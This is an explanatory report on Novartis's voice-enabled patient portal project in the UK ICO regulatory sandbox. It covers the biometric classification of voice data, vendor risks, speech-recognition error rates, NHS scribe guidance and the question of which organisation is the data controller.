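# Novartis's voice technology project in the UK data protection regulator's sandbox

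## What Novartis planned and what it delivered

Between July 2019 and February 2021 the drug company Novartis designed a web portal for NHS patients and clinicians with advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's independent data protection regulator. Patients would use the portal to answer questionnaires about their symptoms from home, and clinicians would use it to read the answers. Novartis also wanted both groups to be able to speak to the portal through a digital assistant instead of typing. Health data would then pass through an outside company's speech software, and Novartis wanted the regulator's view before building this feature. It took the project to the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox, a free service in which the regulator advises organisations as they develop products.

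Novartis offered the portal to the NHS in early 2021 as a typed system. The voice function had not progressed beyond discussion. Most of what is publicly known about the project comes from the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report*, the exit report that the regulator published on 5 February 2021 when Novartis left.

### The sandbox and its trial phase

In the ICO's sandbox, the regulator's staff attend participants' project meetings, walk through the planned uses of data step by step and comment on draft documents. Despite its name, the service does not provide a walled-off computer system for trying out software. Participants bring their own IT, according to the ICO's *The Guide to the Sandbox*.

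The ICO asked for views on the idea in autumn 2018 and opened a trial ("beta") phase to applicants in March 2019. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) put the number of applications at 65, one more than the regulator had announced at the time. The ICO chose ten participants, including Heathrow Airport, which wanted to use facial recognition on passengers, and NHS Digital, which was building a system to record patients' consent to the sharing of their records. Each applicant's product had to use personal data in an innovative way, demonstrably benefit the public, and fall in a difficult or "grey" area of data protection law, where the ICO's existing guidance gave no clear answer.

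Participants also received a statement of "comfort from enforcement", according to a law-firm summary of the rules, Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019). If a participant broke data protection law by accident while developing its product in the sandbox, the ICO would not take immediate enforcement action. Before the scheme opened, the health-privacy group medConfidential (2018) had warned the ICO against creating an "escape route" from the law for "fraudsters and charlatans".

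The protection is narrower than that warning implied, covering only inadvertent breaches. Under the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*, a participant must still report a serious data breach within 72 hours, like anyone else. A later version of the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions* than the one Novartis signed adds that enforcement is unlikely if the participant looked for risks in advance, acted on the ICO's advice and stopped the offending use of data. The protection probably mattered little to Novartis anyway, since the exit report describes meetings, workshops and document reviews, but no trial on patients' data.

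On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) set out. The ICO had advised Novartis before then.

### How much weight the advice carries

The ICO calls the informal advice it gives in the sandbox "steers". Under the current ICO terms, a steer does not bind the courts or the ICO. The ICO may take a different view later if the law changes or new facts come to light, though it promises to consider its earlier advice. The advice is based on what the participant chose to disclose, and the terms state that it is not an audit and will not identify every risk. The participant remains responsible for obeying the law. The ICO made the same points about the courts and responsibility in its entry letter to a later participant, the Gambling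 Commission.

An exit report has a similar standing, since it is the regulator's own summary of a cooperative project. The current terms let the participant comment on the draft but leave the final contents to the ICO. They also forbid participants to tell outsiders about their time in the sandbox without the ICO's written consent, which discourages independent accounts. The exit report is therefore good evidence of what the two sides discussed and what the ICO advised. It is much weaker evidence that the advice would work in a busy clinic, because nobody had tried it there and both sides had an interest in presenting the project as a success. For example, the ICO's review of the trial phase lists "the use of voice recognition in healthcare settings" among the projects that the sandbox had assisted, although the product that resulted from this project had no voice recognition.

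Participants leaving the sandbox could ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort". The ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan?* explains that in this statement the regulator says it saw no sign that the product would break data protection law, though it can withdraw the statement later. The exit report on Novartis contains no such statement. The ICO concluded that two other participants, the financial-crime start-up FutureFlow and the road-safety firm Tonic Analytics, were probably handling data lawfully, but it praised Novartis for building data protection into its design from the start. The ICO's *Supporting Novartis to improve patient care during the pandemic* (2021), which publicised the exit report, said that Novartis had put its plans "on a strong footing in data protection law". This is more favourable than anything in the exit report, but it is not a finding that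 a voice-enabled portal would be lawful.

### The legal terms

The relevant law is the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. It governs personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and assigns each organisation duties according to its role.

A controller decides why and how personal data are used, and carries the main legal duties. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. If a hospital pays a software company to store its patient records, the hospital is the controller and the company is the processor. If the company starts using the records for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. Two organisations that decide together why and how data are used are joint controllers. A firm that designs and sells a product but never handles the data is neither a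 controller nor a processor.

Every controller needs a legal ground, or "lawful basis", for using personal data. It must also meet an extra legal condition to use certain sensitive data, which the law calls special category data. Health information is in this category, so the stricter rule covers almost everything a patient tells the portal, whether typed or spoken. Biometric data, which come from technical analysis of a person's body or behaviour and allow that person to be uniquely identified, are also in this category when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. A voice recording can therefore be special category data because of what the patient says, because software analyses the sound to identify the patient, or for both reasons.

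### The portal and its planned voice function

Novartis began by asking doctors and nurses about their daily work with patients. Their answers led to what the exit report calls the Digital Solution, a web application with one side for patients and one for clinicians, which stored its data on the NHS network. An established NHS technology supplier built it to Novartis's instructions.

The project centred on patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), which are validated questionnaires in which patients rate their own symptoms and functioning. The clinician would choose an existing questionnaire to suit the patient's condition and set reminders, and the patient would fill it in at home. The clinician could then see whether the patient had improved or worsened since the last questionnaire, and bring forward appointments for patients who needed to be seen soon. Novartis and the ICO discussed rheumatology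 and dermatology clinics in particular.

Voice was to be a second way to use the same system. The ICO's exit report gives the example of a clinician who wants to check remotely whether a patient is taking a prescribed medicine. The clinician asks a device aloud for the patient's data, and a voice-processing interface converts the request into machine-readable text. The portal then sends the patient an alert reminding them to supply certain information, and the patient answers aloud. Software converts the answer into data, which appears on the clinician's side of the portal.

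Speech is converted twice in this example, and each conversion would depend on a voice vendor, an outside company whose software turns speech into text or commands. The patient's answer contains health data, and so does the clinician's request, since it links a named person to a treatment. The main new risk that voice added to the project was what a vendor might do with the recordings, and the ICO gave Novartis separate advice on it.

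The case for voice was that it could save time. Health professionals told Novartis that, used well, it could reduce the time they spent typing, looking up data and manually switching between NHS systems. For instance, a clinician could ask how a patient's condition had changed over recent weeks without searching for the record. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from Novartis's own research, and the exit report does not give the number of people consulted or mention any patients among them. Nobody measured the time saved because there was no working voice function to test.

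Novartis had already supported a voice tool for asthma care in the United States, at the Innovation & Digital Health Accelerator, a children's hospital unit that develops digital health products. Clinicians could use the tool to look up treatment guidelines, and patients could use it at home to review educational material. In July 2019, the month Novartis entered the sandbox, the British government announced that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa would provide health information from the NHS website (Glasper, 2019, *The use of voice assisted technology to enhance self care*). Both projects mainly gave users general information, whereas the Novartis portal would have collected information about identified patients and shown it to the people treating them, which is a much more demanding use.

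### Two questions and six objectives

The ICO accepted Novartis into the sandbox on 1 July 2019. A senior case officer visited the company's offices on 30 July to learn about the product and start on a plan, and the ICO approved the plan on 16 October. It set six objectives, which the two sides would pursue together:

1. Map how data would flow through the portal in different clinical situations, and choose suitable uses for testing and for real clinics.
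2. Find out whether any of these uses involved decisions by software alone, which Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricts where they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.
3. Establish whether the portal's speech or voice data would count as biometric data, and whether they would be special category data for that reason.
4. Work out who would be a controller, joint controller or processor once the portal was in use and, depending on the answer, which legal grounds would apply.
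5. Identify measures to keep the data secure and intact, such as checks on outside suppliers, encryption, access controls and training for users.
6. Understand the benefits and difficulties of voice technology in real clinics.

*Combining privacy and innovation*, published in March 2020 by the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, Ian Hulme (2020), includes statements from several sandbox participants. Simon Bristow, head of data privacy at Novartis, named two questions that the company had recognised early on: how to give patients clear information about voice technology, and how to ensure that the data were accurate and of good quality.

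Accuracy has no objective of its own but fits loosely under the fifth and sixth. The ICO dealt with it mainly by telling Novartis what to ask voice vendors. No objective covers clear information for patients, but the sandbox team worked on it through a workshop on how to explain speech processing and a review of an existing privacy notice.

### The launch without voice

The ICO planned to keep participants in the sandbox for no more than twelve months, but the COVID-19 pandemic delayed both the regulator and the participants. Nine of the ten left between June 2020 and March 2021. Novartis's exit report came out nineteen months after the company was accepted into the sandbox.

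The pandemic also changed what Novartis and its NHS clients wanted. Hospitals needed to keep people out of waiting rooms, and a portal that let clinicians follow patients remotely was immediately useful, even without voice. Novartis therefore decided to offer it without the voice function. The ICO's exit report, unlike the regulator's public announcement, also gives a more practical reason: the technical work to add voice had not been done in time for a launch in the first quarter of 2021. Novartis had held talks with several voice vendors, both owners of large platforms and smaller firms that build on them, but the ICO was still framing its advice around vendors the company might choose later. The portal had a different supplier, so it could go ahead without voice.

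Nothing in this account suggests that data protection law stopped the voice function or that the ICO advised against it. The function did not pass any test either, because the decision came before Novartis had chosen a vendor whose contract, software and handling of recordings the ICO could examine.

As a result, some of the objectives were not completed. The exit report's only specific example is legal grounds, part of the fourth objective, which the two sides did not examine in detail. This was because of a separate finding that Novartis would have no legal role in the data once NHS bodies were using the portal, and legal grounds are a matter for controllers. For the rest, the exit report says only that the parties discussed every aspect "conceptually", to help Novartis design a voice product in future. Three other objectives also fell short of the plan. The third ended in a conditional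 answer, because whether a recording is biometric data depends on what a particular vendor's software does with it. The fifth named encryption, which does not come up again in the exit report. The sixth was about real clinics, and no clinic had used the voice function.

Besides the typed portal, the project produced a preliminary data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a draft privacy notice. A DPIA is a written assessment of a project's risks to people and of the measures that reduce them. The UK GDPR requires one where a use of data, particularly with new technology, is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A privacy notice explains to users what happens to their data. Novartis meant to give both documents to the hospital trusts, health boards and GP practices that took up the portal, to spare them some of the work. An NHS body would still have to adapt them to its own circumstances,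 and any later voice function would bring in a new supplier and new risks for both documents to cover.

Novartis told the ICO that it intended to return to voice technology. Its next announcement, in March 2021, was a set of NHS pilots with the software company Cievert (PharmaTimes, *Novartis UK signs digital partnership with Cievert for chronic disease management*, 2021). The exit report does not name the firm that built the portal, but on Novartis' later project page, *IHD Digital Solution*, Cievert's patient-monitoring system has almost the same name as the portal, so the two are very probably the same product.

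## What a voice platform does with a patient's speech

If Novartis had built the voice function, a patient at home might have told the portal, "My joints are stiff for two hours every morning," and a voice vendor's software would have received that sentence as audio. To work out which rules would apply, the ICO and Novartis distinguished speech (what a person says) from voice (how the person sounds).

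### How the law classifies one spoken answer

Software that only transcribes speech extracts the words from a recording and nothing else. A patient's sentence about stiff joints is still personal data, because the portal identifies the speaker. The ICO's exit report does not treat it as biometric data, because the vendor learns nothing about the patient's vocal characteristics.

A vendor might also analyse features of the sound to train its speech recognition model to make fewer mistakes. The exit report classes this as biometric data, but not usually as special category biometric data, because vendors often replace users' names with codes (pseudonymisation) and so do not use the data to identify the speaker.

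When a patient logs in by voice, the software compares the sound of their sentence with a stored sample to confirm that the right person is using the account. Because this identifies the speaker, the voice data is special category biometric data.

| What the software does | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Special category as biometric data? | Special category as health data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
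| Transcribes the words | Yes | Normally no | No | Yes |
| Analyses vocal features to train a model | Yes | Yes | Usually no | Yes |
| Matches the voice at login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most to an NHS body. The stricter rule for health data applies in all three cases because the sentence describes a symptom, so a vendor cannot avoid the rule by showing that its voice analysis identifies nobody. The biometric label still matters because it marks a separate use. A hospital that may use the patient's words for treatment must separately justify using the patient's voice to check identity.

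Three years after the exit report, the ICO (2024) published guidance on biometric recognition that set out a three-part test for biometric data. Information is biometric data only if it relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, results from specific technical processing, and can uniquely identify that person. The guidance gives the example of an employer that records a staff meeting. A listener may recognise a colleague's voice, so the recording is personal data, but it is not biometric data because no software has extracted anything from the voice. If the employer then buys software that stores a voice sample from each member of staff and labels who said what, the employer is handling special category biometric data.

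In its account of model training, the exit report treats analysing a person's voice "to learn something about the way they speak" as producing biometric data. Under the 2024 test, this is true only if the result could single out the speaker with precision, which a rough measure of pitch probably could not. The ICO's 2024 explanation that an organisation can uniquely identify people without knowing their names also weakens the exit report's reliance on pseudonymisation. A vendor that used vocal features to group one patient's recordings together would therefore probably be handling special category biometric data, even if it knew the patient only as a code.

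The meeting example also shows how easily transcription can turn into voice matching. If a patient answers the portal's questions with a carer in the room, the software may tell the two apart by comparing their voices with stored samples. The product then includes biometric identification, even if the vendor describes it as transcription. The law applies even when the software deletes the voice data within a fraction of a second.

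### Voice login and the HMRC case

Novartis decided against voice login after discussing with the ICO whether it was necessary and proportionate to use special category biometric data in health care. The ICO's exit report does not give the details of that discussion, but the later guidance suggests why the case for voice login was weak.

A voice login system first turns a sample of the patient's speech into a template, a digital summary of its distinctive features. At each login it makes a new summary and estimates how similar the two are. They are never identical, so someone has to set a threshold for a match. Lowering the threshold locks out fewer genuine patients but makes it more likely that another person gets into a patient's account. Background noise can also cause a rejection. The portal would therefore still need a password or some other way in, so voice login would add sensitive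 data without replacing the existing method. If the templates leaked, patients could not change their voices as they would change a password. Rheumatology patients with painful hands may find typing a password difficult, but that supports voice login as an option for some people, not as a standard part of the portal.

The ICO had dealt with a large voice-matching system shortly before Novartis entered the sandbox. In January 2017 the tax authority, HMRC, began asking callers to some helplines to record their voice as a password. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained. The ICO's *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019) explained that HMRC did not have adequate consent because it had not told callers they could decline or given them a clear way to do so.

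The ICO ordered HMRC to delete the voice data of about 5 million taxpayers who had enrolled before October 2018, according to Tax Journal's *HMRC to delete voice data for 5m taxpayers*. The order covered only people who had not given explicit consent, and HMRC kept the service for those who had. HMRC also had to make its suppliers delete the same data, according to DWF's *The ICO takes enforcement action*. The regulator pointed to the imbalance of power between HMRC and its callers (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Calls Out HMRC for Illegal Biometric Data Collection*). Patients depend on their hospital at least as much as taxpayers depend on HMRC, so an NHS body would have to offer them a real alternative to voice login.

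### Recordings that a vendor uses for itself

The ICO told Novartis to find out whether its chosen vendor, besides transcribing patients' answers, would collect voice data for its own purposes, and whether users could opt out.

The vendor would become a controller if it trained its own model on the recordings. Because the recordings would contain health information, the vendor would also have to agree specific limits and extra safeguards with the NHS body. Any such use without the NHS body's agreement would be unlawful. In its 2024 guidance, the ICO also treated the provider as a controller for this kind of use, and added that the customer must be able to justify sharing the data.

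This steer gives the NHS body a veto, which is useful when a vendor's standard terms allow training on customers' recordings. Even with the NHS body's agreement, the vendor would need a legal condition for using health data, and the exit report does not suggest one that would cover commercial model training.

Vendors can avoid part of the problem by deleting the audio or making the data anonymous. Accurx and Tandem Health both supply software that records and summarises NHS consultations. According to their impact assessments, Accurx deletes the audio as soon as its software has transcribed it, while Tandem Health (2025) deletes it within five minutes but may use aggregated, anonymised data to improve its service. Data protection law does not cover truly anonymous information, but anonymising identifiable patient data is itself a use of those data, so the contract still has to address it.

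An NHS body should ask a vendor whether it trains on recordings, and what happens to every copy of the audio, the transcript and any data derived from them. It should also ask whether the NHS body can switch off secondary uses for all its patients at once, because a consumer-style opt-out would leave each patient to find the right setting.

### Accidental recording

A device that responds to a wake word, such as "Alexa", listens continuously for the sound pattern of that word. Some large vendors had given assurances that their devices stored this background sound only locally and deleted it within seconds. But if a device mistakes another sound for the wake word, it sends the audio that follows to the vendor's servers. In a clinic, that audio might include a conversation about a different patient. The ICO warned Novartis that this could breach the rules on fairness and transparency, and the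 rule against collecting more personal data than necessary.

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports how often smart speakers woke without hearing their wake word when researchers played them long recordings of speech and other audio. Amazon's speaker woke 99 times when set to respond to "Alexa", 77 times for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". Google's speaker woke 16 times and Apple's 8. The choice of device and wake word made a large difference, but these totals come from a 2020 laboratory test and do not measure how often current devices would wake in a home or clinic.

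The ICO's question for vendors was how a user would activate the system. This is simple in a web portal, because the patient is already looking at a screen and can press a button to speak. Clinicians also start Accurx's consultation software manually. With a button, the device does not need to listen for a wake word, although someone may still forget to stop the recording.

### People who listen to recordings

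When a voice assistant fails to carry out a command, the vendor may have an employee listen to the clip to find out why. The vendor then uses the finding to improve its model. The ICO noted that vendors had not always made this clear to users, though by early 2021 they had improved their explanations and let people opt out.

In that case, a stranger at a technology company might hear the answer from the patient with stiff joints. If a vendor reviews the clips its software could not understand, it will review more clips from people whose accents or speech disorders the software handles badly. An NHS body should ask whether anyone at the vendor or its subcontractors listens to recordings, how the vendor selects them, and whether the contract can forbid the listening.

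### Recognition errors

The ICO also advised Novartis to ask vendors how well their software recognised speech across different dialects, languages and genders. Errors could put wrong health data into the portal, which could lead to a bad clinical decision. Errors could also frustrate users so much that the product would be unworkable.

Recent British research gives an idea of the size of the problem, although it does not involve patients describing symptoms. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) tested eleven versions of speech recognition software for the bank NatWest. Ninety people with various accents read out banking questions, and the researchers then added simulated noise and distortion to the recordings. They used the usual measure, the word error rate, which counts the words that software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken.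 The rate was 6.0% on the clean recordings and 20.0% with other people talking in the background. It reached 28.6% when the researchers combined the effects of different devices, audio compression and fainter speech.

Differences between accents were smaller in most cases. For ten of the eleven versions, the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accent groups was 3.3 percentage points or less, averaged over all recording conditions. The other version, which processed speech in one-second pieces to respond quickly, had an error rate of 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. When the same model processed whole recordings, its error rate for Scottish speakers was 11.4%. A buyer therefore needs figures for the exact set-up patients will use, since a serious problem might not show up in figures for the same model in another configuration.

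The overall error rate is also a poor guide to which words are wrong. In the NatWest tests, a language model turned each transcript into a structured request for information. Even with clean recordings, 21.9% of these requests were wrong in some way, though the language model, rather than the transcription, may have caused some of the errors. Time periods caused the most problems. The speech software repeatedly turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", and the system then gave a confident answer for the wrong number of days. A similar mistake in the portal could record sixty minutes of morning stiffness as sixteen. The clinician would see a plausible answer and might conclude that the patient was improving.

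Error rates can be much higher in real conversations. Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech recognition model, on calls to two Scottish organisations. The error rate was 33.6% for an advice charity in the north-east and 22.2% for a housing association in the south-east, against 3.64% for British and Irish speakers reading aloud in a studio. Accent is only one possible reason. The calls were spontaneous, the sound quality was worse and the callers used specialised terms, while Whisper may have been trained on the studio recordings. Some of the counted errors were also only differences in spelling or date format. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to rely on a vendor's results from clean, scripted speech.

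Torgbi and colleagues reduced the model's errors by training it further on similar recordings. After training on 47 hours of the charity's calls, its error rate on other calls to the charity fell from 33.6% to 24.0%. With 46 hours of the housing association's calls, the rate there fell from 22.2% to 17.3%.

This complicates the ICO's advice. Recordings of Scottish rheumatology patients would best help software to understand them, but these are also the recordings an NHS body has most reason to keep from a vendor. A ban on training protects privacy but may leave some patients with a worse service. The ICO's approach of agreed limits and safeguards allows a compromise, and NatWest provides one possible example. Haq and colleagues adapted openly available models inside the bank, so it did not have to give its recordings to an outside vendor for training. A processor could do something similar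 under the NHS body's instructions, if that body had a legal ground for the training and the money and staff to supervise it.

Before buying a voice platform, an NHS body should ask for error rates for numbers, durations and drug names, measured on ordinary devices with people who resemble its patients. Those people should include men and women, speakers of English as a second language and people with speech disorders.

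### Current NHS guidance on recording consultations

The NHS now uses voice software widely, but for a different purpose from the one Novartis had in mind. Products known as ambient scribes record a conversation between clinician and patient, transcribe it, and draft a note or letter. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers by October 2026. Scribes have made the errors that the ICO warned about. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found them getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026).

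The guidance on suppliers' own use of data is stricter than the ICO's advice to Novartis. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in June 2026, tells NHS organisations to ensure that suppliers do not use patient data "for purposes beyond the care of the individual". The ICO had allowed for such use if the NHS body agreed. But the March 2026 edition, which a working group that included the ICO reviewed, did not cover the development and training of new AI products, and noted that different requirements apply to them. The guidance also does not explain whether a supplier may anonymise patient data and then use them to improve an existing product, as Tandem Health's assessment allows.

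The guidance largely lets each organisation decide what happens to the audio. Once a clinician has approved the summary, the organisation "could" delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the product's safety and accuracy. A supplier that deletes audio immediately protects privacy, but nobody can then check a disputed note against what the patient said. The guidance has no specific rule on supplier staff listening to recordings, although the limit on what the data can be used for seems to rule out listening merely to improve the product.

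It also does not mention biometric data, which is a gap because some scribes label who is speaking. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, tells buyers to ask whether a product does this, but does not connect the question to the ICO's test. A scribe that recognised a clinician from a stored voice sample would need the same legal justification as the meeting software in the ICO's example.

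The July guidance covers the other risks mainly through questions for suppliers. Buyers should ask whether the user has to start the recording, how long the supplier keeps each type of data, and on what legal basis. They should also confirm that the product works for patients with different accents, but they must set their own measures of accuracy. Buyers can't rely on the supplier registry to settle these questions, since suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. The medical device regulator may not have checked a product either. NHS England's letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explained that, under rules announced in July 2026, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes are not medical devices. In the same letter, NHS England tells NHS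 boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and to deal with changes when a supplier updates its AI model.

The main safeguard against a scribe's errors is that a clinician must check every note before it enters the patient's record. This works because the clinician took part in the conversation and can notice that "sixty" has become "sixteen". In Novartis's planned system, the patient would have spoken alone at home, and the clinician would have seen only the resulting data. Only the patient could have caught such a mistake, so a voice-enabled portal would need to show or read back each answer for the patient to confirm. The exit report does not mention such a step.

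## Who is responsible for the data and who must inform patients

If speech software recorded "sixty minutes" as "sixteen", the patient would need to know which organisation had to correct the error. Under the UK GDPR the controller must do this, so the ICO and Novartis worked out early in the sandbox who that would be. The two candidates were the NHS body and Novartis. The firm that built the portal and any voice vendor would also handle patients' data, but normally on another organisation's instructions.

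### The ICO's reasoning on roles

The ICO and Novartis agreed that the NHS body would be a controller, because its clinicians have a legal duty to treat the patients who use the portal and it is the organisation those patients deal with. They then discussed the harder question of whether Novartis would be a joint controller with it.

There was a good case for joint control. Novartis was designing the portal in consultation with NHS clinicians. It would choose the personal data fields that patients had to complete, which gave it "significant influence over the means of the processing". Novartis also considered that it shared the NHS's general aim of better treatment and care.

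The ICO found the case against joint control stronger. NHS bodies already use information about symptoms to treat patients, and the portal gives them a more efficient way to do it. The NHS body decides whether to adopt the portal, what the legal grounds are for using the data, and how long to keep it. Its clinicians decide which patients may use the portal and how to act on the answers. The ICO therefore concluded that the NHS body determined both why and how the portal used patients' data. Novartis and the NHS might design a product together without jointly controlling the data that later passes through it.

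The portal's builder took instructions from Novartis during the design stage, but would be a processor for the NHS body because it would run the live system on that body's instructions and under a contract with it. Novartis would have no access to patients' data once the portal was in use, so the ICO thought the company was unlikely to be a processor and concluded that it would have no data protection role.

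The ICO accepted that Novartis had significant influence over the means of processing, yet treated the NHS body as the one that determined them. This is a weak point in its reasoning, because choosing whether to adopt a finished product is different from choosing what data it collects. A later ICO text, the June 2025 draft of *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, lists six decisions that controllers make, and the portal can be checked against them.

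| Controller's decision | Who would make it for the portal |
|---|---|
| Whether to collect the data | The NHS body, by adopting the portal |
| What types of data to collect | Novartis, by choosing the fields, and the clinician, by choosing the questionnaire |
| What to use the data for | The NHS body, which uses them for treatment |
| Whose data to collect | The clinicians |
| How long to keep the data | The NHS body |
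| How to answer people's requests about their rights | The NHS body |

The NHS body makes or shares every decision, so it is clearly a controller. Novartis may be one too, depending on how significant its part in the second decision is.

### Two EU rulings on joint control

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in July 2018 that joint controllers do not all need access to the data. The case, *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat*, began when Finland's data protection board restricted the collection of personal data by Jehovah's Witnesses who preached door to door. The religious community argued that its members' notes were the members' own affair. The court held that the community took part in deciding why and how members used the data, because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The test was whether the community had influenced the use of the data for its own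 purposes.

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023), is closer to Novartis's situation. Lithuania's public health centre selected a company to create an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19, and the centre's staff helped to draft its questions. In April and May 2020, 3,802 people used the app, but the centre never bought it and later asked the company to remove the centre's name. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre then argued that the company was the sole controller, while the company claimed to be only a processor.

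The court held that a body that commissions an app can be its controller even if it never handles the data, signs a contract or approves the release. The centre that commissioned this app would avoid being its controller only if it had expressly objected before the app became available. The European Law Blog (2024) noted that the centre apparently had no access to the data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Controllership in App Development* summarises the opinion of the Advocate General, the court's legal adviser, that commissioning the app was not enough in itself. It also mattered that the centre had helped decide which data the app collected.

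Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, CJEU decisions from before the end of 2020, including the Jehovah's Witnesses ruling, still bind most UK courts, although the Supreme Court and some others may depart from them. That ruling concerned the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the CJEU later relied on it when applying the GDPR in the Lithuanian case. The Lithuanian ruling came after 2020, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

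Novartis's lack of access therefore does not rule out joint control, though it is a good reason to conclude that Novartis was not a processor. Like the Lithuanian centre, Novartis commissioned a health tool and shaped its questions. The main difference is purpose, because the Lithuanian app carried out the centre's own task of tracking exposure to the virus, whereas Novartis has no patients to treat. An NHS body must choose the portal before any patient can use it, and then collects the answers for its own clinical work.

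### Novartis's interest in the results

What Novartis later published about its NHS pilots makes this distinction less clear. The exit report mentions only the shared aim of better care. On its page for a rheumatology pilot in Leeds, which began in December 2021, Novartis listed benefits it expected for itself. They included aggregated data about the hospital trust that identified no patients, a better reputation, and more opportunities for the appropriate use of rheumatology medicines, including its own. Novartis also described Cievert, the software company, as acting "on behalf of Novartis" when it determined which clinical data to collect, including questionnaire answers and information imported from other hospital systems, such as blood test results.

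These benefits weaken the ICO's conclusion because they give Novartis purposes of its own, and the CJEU's test depends on such purposes. The best reply is that an interest in the outcome of care is not a purpose for using the data. A company that sells blood pressure tablets may profit when clinics measure more people's blood pressure, but the clinics still take the measurements to treat their patients. Likewise, Novartis gains a sale only if a clinician, following local or national guidelines, decides that a patient needs one of its medicines. The Leeds clinicians also worked on the system in frequent meetings with Cievert, so Novartis did not simply impose a design on them.

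Responsibility for the aggregated data is a separate question. According to the project plan, the baseline report was due before the system went live, so its figures presumably came from existing hospital records rather than the portal. As with a voice vendor's anonymised data, the law covers the work of producing the statistics from patients' records but not the finished statistics. If Novartis specified the figures it wanted for its own planning, it might be a joint controller for that work alone. The CJEU accepts that joint controllers can be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

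The ICO's answer is reasonable for everyday care, but less secure than the exit report suggests. It would probably no longer hold if Novartis received data on individual patients, or set the portal's alerts to increase sales instead of following the clinicians' criteria. If Novartis became a joint controller, it would need its own legal ground for using health data. It would also have to agree openly with each NHS body which of them would inform patients and answer their requests.

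### Data protection by design

"Data protection by design" means building the law's requirements into a product from the start, for example by leaving out questions the clinic does not need or letting staff delete a patient's answers. "By default" means that the standard settings use no more data than each purpose requires. Article 25 of the UK GDPR places both duties on controllers. Recital 78, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the articles, encourages product makers to consider data protection too, so that their customers can comply, but does not require them to.

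On the ICO's analysis, Novartis had no duty under Article 25. The regulator still recommended that every organisation in a supply chain follow it if the finished product will use personal data. This makes sense because the NHS body has the duty but did not design the product. If Novartis had specified a portal that could not delete answers, a hospital could only have refused it or paid for changes. The ICO also said that a product that already takes account of the law may give suppliers an advantage when they compete for contracts. Suppliers gain that advantage only if buyers check, and a hospital that needed remote monitoring urgently in early 2021 may not have had much time to do so.

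The ICO's 2025 draft on smart devices used firmer wording than the exit report. It told makers of electronic toys that they "must" follow data protection by design even if they collect no information from the toys. Another part of the draft, *About this guidance*, reserves "must" for legal requirements. The exit report's softer wording fits Article 25 better, since the article does not apply to a manufacturer that controls no data.

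The draft DPIA and privacy notice were the most practical results for the NHS. Novartis and the builder knew which fields the portal contained and where the data went. Without the drafts, each NHS body would have had to get this information from them. Each NHS body remained responsible for its finished documents and had to add its own legal grounds and rules on keeping data.

A supplier that drafts the risk assessment for its own product also has a conflict of interest. Novartis wanted hospitals to adopt the portal and had little reason to dwell on its risks. An NHS body should therefore check such a draft against the contract and the working system, and add any risks the supplier is unlikely to raise, such as a drug company's influence over the questions that inform prescribing.

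### The privacy notice

The controller must tell people clearly and concisely what it does with their data. The ICO acknowledged that this is hard when several vendors supply parts of one product, because a complete account soon becomes too long to read. The duty fell on the NHS bodies, but Novartis decided to write text for the portal on their behalf. It and the ICO began with a notice that the portal's builder already used in its work for the NHS. The ICO's main advice was to:

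- avoid vague wording and describe what really happens to the data;
- put the most important information first and the detail in later layers;
- give patients and clinicians separate headings, so that neither group has to read what does not apply to it;
- identify the controller and its purposes, link to the controller's own wider notice at the top, and check with the controller that the text is accurate.

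For a voice function, "we may share your data with partners to improve our services" would fail on the first point. A better opening might be: "When you press the microphone button, another company turns your words into text. It deletes the recording within five minutes. Your clinic keeps the text." The next layer could name the company and explain where it stores the audio. A notice this precise helps patients, but it is true of only one vendor and one set-up, so the NHS body would need a contract requiring the vendor to warn it of any change.

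The exit report does not discuss whether the notice should mention Novartis. If Novartis has no legal role, the notice need not list it as a controller. Many patients would still want to know that a drug company helped choose the questions. A sentence saying so, and that Novartis cannot see their answers, would be easy to include and might prevent suspicion later.

### Explaining voice processing

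The ICO and Novartis held a workshop on how to explain speech and voice processing to users. They considered the needs of vulnerable people and the value of involving users in shaping the information. Novartis was to apply these ideas if it resumed work on voice technology, but the exit report contains no sample wording and no sign that patients tested any. Written notices may be least suitable for the people who benefit most from voice technology. For example, a patient with poor eyesight might choose to speak because reading the screen is difficult.

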